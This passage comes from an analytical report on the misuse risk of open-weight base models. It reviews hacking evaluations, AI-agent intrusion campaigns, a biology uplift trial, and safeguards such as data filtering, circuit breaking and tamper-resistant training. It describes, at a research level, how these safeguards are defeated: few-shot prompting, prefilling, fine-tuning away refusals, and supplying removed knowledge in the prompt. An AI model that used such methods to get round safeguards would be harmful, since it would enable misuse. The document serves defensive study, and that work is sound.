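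This objection is a good argument against judging releases one at a time, but it gives little reason for special rules on base models. If a base model adds no risk beyond that of the assistant published with it, 20 such base models also add none. The accumulated risk comes from open models in general becoming more capable, so the objection supports limits on the whole release or on capable base models published alone.

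A related dispute is whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to publish later. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if American developers abandoned open models, Chinese ones would spread further and might be more dangerous. On that view, holding back a model achieves little, because attackers will soon have another one. But every developer can reason this way, so each can call its own addition small while together they publish everything. Hedlin concludes more cautiously that the US should develop open models whose safeguards users cannot easily remove.

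Competitors' behaviour is also too unpredictable to fully support the argument that someone else was about to release an equivalent model. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Chinese developers were becoming more cautious after their government proposed an export ban on AI tools for cyberattacks. Alibaba launched its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot published models with reduced offensive abilities. If this continues, developers will find that argument harder to make.

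### Four kinds of release

The value of withholding a base model, or of putting a safeguard in its training data or weights, depends on what else the developer publishes.

| What the developer publishes | Likely route to misuse | What withholding the base model would change | What protecting the base model would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and assistant | Using the assistant without its refusals, or prompting the base model with examples | Little, because the assistant is still available | Little, unless the assistant is equally hard to misuse |
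| Base model only | Prompting with examples, or fine-tuning | A lot if no comparable open model exists, otherwise little | A lot on the same condition, if the safeguard survives fine-tuning |
| Assistant only | Using the assistant without its refusals | Nothing, because the developer already withholds it | Nothing directly, though a safeguard added before post-training may carry over to the assistant |
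| Base model and assistant, both without dangerous knowledge | Supplying the missing facts in the prompt, or teaching them to the model | Very little on the filtered subject | The filter already protects both models on that subject |

A developer that publishes both a base model and an assistant model would do better to apply the same standard to both, based on whichever is easier to misuse, than to set a rule for the base model alone. For most attackers the easier one will be the assistant, but it could be the base model if the assistant's safeguards are unusually strong.

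Withholding a base model could make a large difference to risk only when the developer releases no other version of it. Even then, the decision should depend on how capable the model is. A small research model with many open equivalents adds almost no risk, and restricting it like the most capable open model in the world would mostly burden researchers.

When a developer publishes only the assistant version of a model, attackers can't prompt the base model, but they can still remove the assistant's refusals and use it. People who study pretraining lose the model they need. A ban on publishing base models would have the same effects. A developer might have other reasons to publish only an assistant, but reducing misuse is a weak one while refusals are so easy to remove.

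Filtering training data is most promising when both the base model and its assistant version are open, because the assistant is built from a model that never learned the material. But filtering covers only the chosen subject. A model filtered for biology can still write fraudulent emails, so the filtering doesn't change the fraud risk of releasing both models. Hacking is harder to filter out because ordinary programming uses many of the same skills. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive hacking material from training is a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

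### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the risk depends on how capable open models are. In July 2026, AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the second, a model working alone had to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. The network described in most detail had about 20 machines, and attacking it required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

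GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) similarly judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6.

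Price also matters to an attacker. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the main network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that open models might not match the large jump that the newest closed models had made in April 2026. The Decoder later reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at turning known browser flaws into working attacks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model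 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

None of this measures base models. AISI tested post-trained models that could use software tools over long periods, whereas the base models in *ContractBench* failed every task that required a tool. Without further training, a base model would probably do much worse on a simulated network. The gap is still indirectly relevant, because a skilled team could turn a strong base model into a hacking agent, though starting from the published assistant, if there is one, would usually be easier.

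### Reported misuse

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported the largest recent case in October 2026. A hacking group with links to China had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had gone on to work inside nine of them. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140 targets, though it had only moderate confidence in some of those findings.

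The group ran its agents with ARTEX, a program that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of what it has found, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks. The agents mostly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator stayed in charge.

The agents mainly added speed and scale. Their techniques were familiar, but a CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that they could run more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with at most about 40 for a person. This counts as added risk under the marginal-risk test because it lets a small team attack far more targets at once, even if the team could have broken into any one of them by hand.

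It is less clear how much of this addition came from publishing weights. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX can also connect to models that companies host themselves, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the attackers were paying for DeepSeek's hosted service, the open weights made no difference. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that an FBI alert in November said ARTEX users favoured DeepSeek's Flash models for their ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails. The article also reports that Amazon caught ARTEX agents stealing access keys for AI models, which would be pointless if attackers could do everything they wanted on their own machines.

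AI agents don't always help attackers break in, either. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a hacker whose agent picked targets and downloaded published attack code without supervision. The agent saved a lot of time in choosing targets, but all of its autonomous attacks failed. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three.

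Neither hacking case is evidence about base models, because the reports don't mention one. That is unsurprising, since agents need to use tools reliably, and models learn to do this in post-training.

Outside hacking, the clearest harm from open models involves images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is a strong reason for concern about releasing weights that others can fine-tune, but it provides little evidence about in-context learning in language models, since the harm came from changing the weights.

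The closest case involving a base language model is probably WormGPT, a tool that criminals advertised in 2023 for writing fraudulent emails. The security company SlashNext reported that it was built on GPT-J, an open base model from 2021, and that its maker claimed to have trained it further on material about malware. If the claim was true, the maker misused a base model by fine-tuning it. No public report appears to document anyone misusing a base model by putting harmful examples in the prompt, as Wang and colleagues describe.

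This absence is stronger evidence for some types of harm than for others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Someone who writes scam emails or looks up dangerous information on a private computer leaves nothing to show which model they used. Hacking campaigns leave more traces. Investigators recovered transcripts in the CrowdStrike case, and the hacker whose agent kept failing was exposed when the agent misconfigured a file server. The FBI based its findings on systems that attackers controlled, and the models it named, such as DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi, are available as assistants. So there is some evidence that hackers prefer assistants to base models, but almost no evidence either way about fraud or biology.

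### A direct measurement in biology

Evidence about biology comes mostly from experiments. The largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), measures marginal risk directly by comparing people who had AI models and the internet with people who had only the internet. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins.

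The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

This does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical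 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit fits the data best, but the range also includes no benefit and a more than twofold increase.

The trial's participants all used hosted assistants rather than base models. These were the leading assistants from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. They were generally stronger than the open models of mid-2025 and easier for a beginner to use, so an open base model of that time would probably have helped these novices no more than the assistants did, and perhaps less. This inference does not cover the more capable models of late 2026. It also does not cover trained biologists, who can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, and who may be able to fine-tune a base model or find someone who can.

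## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Filtering the training data can limit misuse through examples in the prompt because most of the facts in a model's answers come from pretraining. Filtering also happens before the model is trained, so it covers the base model and everything people later build on it.

A gap in the training data should also be harder to undo than a change made afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour, and a little more of it brings the old ability back.

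### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that knew little about biological weapons but were otherwise normal. They used related but fairly harmless knowledge, mostly from virology and genetics, as a stand-in for real weapons information.

The filter had two stages. For the first, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This search takes little compute, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents passed it and needed no further checks.

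In the second stage, a classifier scored the documents that the keywords had flagged, and the pipeline dropped those that scored above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues made the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and from other text. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the main language model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

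The strictest version, the "strong filter", skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak filter" used the classifier, but only on text for the last phase of training. In this phase, called annealing or mid-training, developers give the model a larger share of high-quality and specialised material. The keywords flagged 9.36% of the annealing documents, but the classifier cleared almost half of those, so the weak filter removed only 4.96%. If the pretraining documents were similar, the strong filter removed roughly 4% of them for no benefit.

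O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered data. The filtered datasets were smaller, so the other models were trained on some documents twice to reach the same total. None of the models was formally trained to follow instructions, so the results are directly relevant to base models.

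The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

### What examples could still bring out

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge of hazardous biology with a public set of multiple-choice questions in two formats. In one, the model picked from four options shown together. In the other, which they call "cloze", the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options. The cloze format is harder to pass by clever guessing, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

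The researchers also tried a few-shot prompt with 16 example questions and answers. With this kind of prompt, the filtered models did worse on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered model, so filtering reduced how much hazardous knowledge the examples could elicit. But the filtered models still answered them more accurately than unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful material. Filtering was therefore the weaker of the two safeguards against this attack. A model with both resisted it well.

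This looks odd if the filtered models lacked the knowledge. Two likely reasons are that the filter missed some documents and that examples help a model guess. A model can't learn from sixteen solved questions which mutations a virus acquired, but it can learn what right answers in the field tend to look like, which helps when the options are visible. O'Brien and colleagues suspect something similar in another of their attacks, which altered the model's internal activity directly. It worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the options were shown and failed in the cloze format.

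The experiment used exam questions, not requests for help with an attack. It shows that filtering limits what a model can answer, but gives no reason to expect a filtered base model to refuse harmful requests. Given a few harmful examples and a harmful question, the model would probably comply, but with a vague or wrong answer. A judge that rates answers on obedience and fluency, as GPT-4 partly did for Wang and colleagues, could easily mistake this for a correct, detailed answer.

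### Teaching the subject back

Filtering did best against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords, making two passes that took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, all added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps at most, and often within a few dozen.

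O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change. This matters for Wang and colleagues' requirement that others should still be able to build specialised models on a protected base model. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents will not remove the safeguard by accident.

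Running ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle in itself. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good training material to be the real difficulty. The question sets and document collections they borrowed, which cover more than biology, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think a malicious group might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

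That estimate is from 2025 and is the weakest part of the argument. Much of the hazardous collection consists of scientific papers, so an attacker would mainly need to find and sort existing text, and AI agents have reduced the labor this takes. A developer that filters its data also creates a collection of the documents an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution.

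Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data makes the model less useful to people who can't retrain it and more expensive to misuse for those who can. The first effect is more dependable, and it covers the ordinary users for whom prompting with examples is the easiest route to misuse.

As well as filtering out hazardous documents, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the hazardous documents, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with radical changes to the text. They mixed these into the annealing data. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real subject in later attacks, but there was no convincing gain over filtering alone. In many cases, fine-tuning on the false documents raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues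 suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, made the models better at guessing.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that a person puts in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the hazardous collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions from them. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The closed-book version of the test gave the model only the question, and the open-book version also included the abstract.

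The filtered models performed well on the open-book version, as the unfiltered model did, because filtering did not remove the general ability to read a passage and answer questions about it. Models with circuit breaking, however, often failed to give the right answer even when the abstract contained it. No model, whatever its safeguards, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book prompt.

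The result is less alarming than it may seem. O'Brien and colleagues remark that an attacker who can have the model search for the missing information could also search for it directly, so the model probably adds little. The test's design supports them more than they point out, because every question was supposed to be trivial for a non-expert holding the abstract. Anyone able to run the open-book attack could therefore have read the answer in the abstract without the model's help.

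The remark is less convincing for harder work. A person may have the right papers but be unable to follow them, combine them or work out why a procedure failed. A model that reasons well could help with all of this even if its training data covered little of the subject, and the open-book test did not measure this kind of help. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had internet access and still mostly failed, which suggests that finding information is often not the main problem.

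Prompts can also hold more text than they used to. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model can process up to one million tokens at once, a limit called its context window. The hazardous documents average a little over 6,000 tokens, so about 160 would fit, less than 1% of the collection. The attacker would also have to know which 160 to choose. A long prompt is therefore a poor replacement for pretraining on a whole field, but it could be enough for one narrow task.

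Developers who host their own models can make use of this weakness by filtering the training data, then connecting the model to a database of the missing material only for users they trust, such as vetted biologists.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering has worked much less well against general bad behaviour. In 2025, two research groups, one led by Maini and the other by Li, filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. Some of the resulting models were easier to attack through the prompt than models given the same safety training after unfiltered pretraining.

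O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on models from Maini's *Safety Pretraining* project, whose safety measures had sharply reduced harmful completions. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and they were vulnerable to few-shot prompts. A model that rarely produces harmful completions under ordinary prompts can therefore still be misused through examples in the prompt.

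Both groups suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true only of what they call propensities, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model can put together an insult from ordinary language, without any special facts. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far better than a general claim that filtering works or doesn't.

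If they are right, filtering could have prevented only a small part of the misuse that Wang and colleagues demonstrated. Four of the eight categories of request in that experiment (hate speech, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy) mainly require a model that can write ordinary text and doesn't refuse. Some requests about malware, physical harm or illegal activity depend on specialised facts, and filtering might have made those answers worse.

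Even for knowledge, the breadth of the subject seems to matter. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field can give lasting protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not. They don't explain the difference, but a small gap is presumably easier to fill. A model that knows other virology can infer some of what is missing about one virus and learn the rest from a few documents. This is a problem for developers, because biologists would prefer a narrow filter, which is the kind least likely to last.

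### Hacking skills and ordinary programming

Hacking is hard to filter for a different reason: it overlaps with ordinary programming. In their survey of the field, Casper and colleagues listed as an open question whether filtering could limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Moonshot has since published some of the first figures from a large commercial model.

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of its open-weight model Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody was deliberately teaching it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The company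 removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

It then measured the effect on its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts, with the usual protections switched on. The Indian Express reported the scores of the two versions of K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) added those of two other open models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

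| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, release version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable version without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the release version still solves four tasks in five and is far ahead of its predecessor. Without filtering, the extra training would have raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3. Filtering removed about a sixth of that gain.

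There are at least two possible reasons why the effect was so small. General coding skill may account for most of the ability to exploit flaws, in which case no filter could remove that ability without damaging coding skill. Or the filtering may have come too late, because K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3 and started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence about how well filtering would work on a base model. Separating them would require filtering the same material from the start of pretraining and measuring how much programming ability the model lost.

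Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would advance what AI can do in hacking, not to make the model harmless. The cuts helped with the more modest goal of adding little to what attackers could already get. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash without the cuts, but it scored lower, so an attacker choosing between the two on this test alone would have picked DeepSeek's model.

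But a standard that depends on other models becomes looser as they improve. Maier reports that Moonshot also defended the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months and were still ahead of it. As closed models get better at hacking, this standard allows open models to do the same if they stay slightly behind. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the simulated 32-step network attack, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Even after the filtering, K3's successor scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's test.

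The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent filtered material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data for Hy4, an open model released on 4 November 2026, and limited the security data to "defensive" content. Reverse engineering means taking a finished program apart to see how it works, and penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Defenders routinely do both, so a filter this broad will probably also make the model worse at some defensive work.

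### When a filter misses too much

Filtering can also fail on a subject where it should work. Casper and colleagues report that it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological hazards in some studies, but that Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2025. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter a great deal.

It is hard to say which details, because developers publish so little about their filters. Several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material out of pretraining data by the time of *Deep Ignorance*, but the paper found that none had given precise information on what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the result. A bare statement that a developer filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Moonshot's comparison of two versions of the same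 model is much more informative, and other developers could report the same kind of comparison.

A filter that works in a study could fail in a commercial model, partly because commercial models are larger. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, and weaker than other open models of similar size. The researchers stopped training once the models passed 50% on the original set of hazardous questions, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so even the unfiltered model had fairly little hazardous knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters.

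Suppose, for illustration, that a training set has 500 million documents and 0.1% of them, or 500,000, are hazardous. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents still leaves 5,000, about a fifth as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to retrain their models. A small model might learn almost nothing from 5,000 documents scattered through so much other text, but a much larger one might learn a good deal.

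The filter also has to recognise the material in every form it takes. A list of English keywords will miss the same facts in Chinese or in a diagram, and O'Brien and colleagues worked only with text. Models can also sometimes infer things that no single document states, and a filter that judges one document at a time can't prevent this. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that each look harmless, and the risk presumably grows as models get better at reasoning.

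More precise methods could reduce the amount of useful text lost to filtering. A developer could remove only the dangerous words or passages from a document, so that one chapter would not exclude a whole textbook. A developer could also train the network so that dangerous text changes only a reserved part of it, then delete that part. This would allow the developer to keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the reduced one. The deletion would have to happen before release, because anyone who downloaded the full weights could keep the reserved part. Both methods need some way to recognise dangerous text, and the second works only if the dangerous knowledge stays in the reserved part.

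## Safeguards added to the weights after pretraining

Developers have to filter data before pretraining, so adding this safeguard to a finished base model means training it again. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 chip-hours each, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100s. Changing the finished weights takes much less compute, and a developer can try again if the result is poor.

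The usual safeguard added after pretraining is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. A model can only refuse a request if it treats the prompt as a request, so this training is part of turning a base model into an assistant. A safeguard for a base model should instead preserve its general ability to predict text and interfere only where the text is dangerous.

### Why developers can't just switch off in-context learning

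In-context learning isn't a separate component that a developer could delete to stop misuse through examples in the prompt. If Xie and colleagues are right, it follows from the model's ability to infer what kind of document it has been given, which the model also needs to continue a French letter in French or keep the columns of a table in order. A model that ignored such patterns would predict almost all text worse, and its users would lose the main way of giving a base model a task without training it.

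A more realistic goal is to keep the general ability and block its use on dangerous subjects. "Unlearning" covers many methods that try to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes two aims that are often both called unlearning, removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. The difference matters for open weights because someone who has the weights may be able to undo suppression with little effort, but would have to teach the model removed knowledge again or supply it in the prompt.

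### Removed knowledge can return through the prompt

Even removing a concept completely may not be enough. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger, the model still knows what cats and stripes are, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and ask questions about it. The developer could remove stripes as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

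In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and x a question about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues' concern is that

M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x),

which means that the altered model, given a suitable prompt, answers much as the original did. The same argument applies to filtering, because no unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the material.

The severity of this problem depends on how much of the missing information the user has to supply. Shumailov and colleagues offer an argument without measurements. A user who could write out everything the model lacks about a technical field would hardly need the model. The argument is strongest when little information is missing and the model knows a lot about the surrounding subject. This fits Casper and colleagues' conclusion that filtering out a niche topic gives less lasting protection than filtering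 out a whole field.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also need filters that catch attempts to reintroduce the knowledge. Filters work for a hosted model, but people who download a model can leave them out. Shumailov and colleagues also discuss teaching the model that some knowledge is off limits. They doubt that this would be fully reliable, because the developer has to foresee the harmful uses and a user may be able to divide a task into parts that look harmless. Still, it is the only one of the two safeguards that a developer can include in the download, and circuit breaking is one way to attempt it.

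### Circuit breaking

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on harmful text become useless for continuing that text, while its activations on harmless text stay as they were. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do this by minimising a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

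L = c_s · L_s + c_r · L_r

L_s = max(0, cos(rep_M(x_s), rep_cb(x_s)))

L_r = ‖rep_M(x_r) − rep_cb(x_r)‖₂

Here x_s is a sample of harmful text and x_r is a sample of harmless text. M is the original model, which stays fixed, and cb is the copy being trained. Their activations on text x are rep_M(x) and rep_cb(x).

The term L_s applies to harmful text. It uses cosine similarity, written cos, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lowering L_s therefore turns the copy's activations away from their original direction. The max keeps L_s from falling further once they reach a right angle, where Zou and colleagues expect them to be least useful for the harmful continuation.

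The term L_r is the straight-line distance between the old and new activations on harmless text, so it grows if the training disturbs them. Without this term, training could reduce L_s by scrambling the copy's activations on all text.

The coefficients c_s and c_r balance the two terms and change during training. At step t out of T, c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T, where α is a constant. At the start, c_s is α and c_r is zero, so only the term for disrupting harmful text has any effect. By the end, both are α/2. Zou and colleagues train only small added sets of weights, called low-rank adapters, so the method takes little compute.

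Circuit breaking suits base models because it acts on the content of the text, so it works even when there is no request to refuse. For models that already refused harmful requests, Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the requests from the harmful training samples and keep only the answers. A base model with circuit breaking would probably produce gibberish on a dangerous subject instead of a refusal, but it would still behave like a base model on other subjects.

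Zou and colleagues tested circuit breaking on two assistants, not on base models. Across ten test conditions, nine of which included an attack, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral 7B assistant. Both models' scores on the conversation test MT-Bench fell by less than 0.1 points out of ten. The most relevant attack for base models is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets it continue. Prefilling succeeded against the Llama model 84.9% of the time before circuit breaking and 3.3% afterwards.

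These figures probably overstate how well the defence protects open-weight models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate against the same defence with an improved attack that requires access to the weights.

### Circuit breaking on a base model

O'Brien and colleagues provide the closest test of circuit breaking on base models. They used hazardous biology as the harmful text and put adapters at six of their models' 32 layers. General ability fell only slightly, about as much as with filtering.

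Circuit breaking was better than filtering at resisting few-shot prompts and at stopping models from using dangerous passages in the prompt. It partly answers Shumailov and colleagues because it blocks the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtering did better on average against prompts that a program had optimised to bring out dangerous knowledge.

Blocking the subject makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers in a way that general tests don't detect. A biologist who pastes in a virology paper and asks a question about it may get the same useless answer as an attacker. The developer of a filtered model can still give vetted biologists the missing papers to include in their prompts, but circuit breaking would keep the model from answering usefully about them.

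Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also soon undid the protection. That text did not teach the subject, so circuit breaking must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

This is a bigger weakness than failing against a determined attacker, because a company that adapts the model to its own documents could unknowingly remove the safeguard and then publish the result. An attacker also doesn't need to collect any dangerous text to remove it. Judged by Wang and colleagues' requirements, a base model with circuit breaking remains easy to adapt, but the adapted models can't be relied on to stay safe.

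### Training a model to withstand attacks

Other methods simulate attacks during training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats a model as two parts, one that turns text into activations and one that turns activations into predictions. A program alters the activations between them, within a size limit, to push the model towards a harmful answer. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives a harmless answer. The method is meant to expose harmful abilities that no one has yet found a prompt for.

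O'Brien and colleagues combined latent adversarial training with circuit breaking. The combination did about as well as circuit breaking alone, though it tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better. Ordinary fine-tuning undid it too.

Tamper-resistant training simulates fine-tuning instead. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and runs a short fine-tuning attack of 64 steps on it. It then checks how well the attacked model handles the dangerous subject, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle 750 times. The objective is to choose weights θ that minimise

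λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still bad at the dangerous subject, and L_retain is low when the protected model still handles harmless text well. The two λs weight these aims.

How long the safeguard withstood an attack depended on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to raise the error sharply for the first few steps, and the attacker then quickly recovered. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous text worked throughout the simulated attack.

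"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method that circuit breaking developed from. The scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Dangerous subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, no safeguard | Other subjects, TAR |
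|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

RMU appeared to work until someone attacked it. TAR held up much better, but it lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for a model that people are supposed to build on. TAR also had some failures that the averages don't show, since it was less reliable against attacks that trained only a small set of added weights.

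TAR did far less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the refusal-trained model complied with 72.5% of harmful requests on average, and the TAR version complied with 63.9%. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that precise knowledge is easier to keep out of a model than a general willingness to comply. Tamirisa and colleagues did not design TAR to resist attacks through the prompt, so it doesn't directly address in-context misuse.

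### Independent tests of tamper resistance

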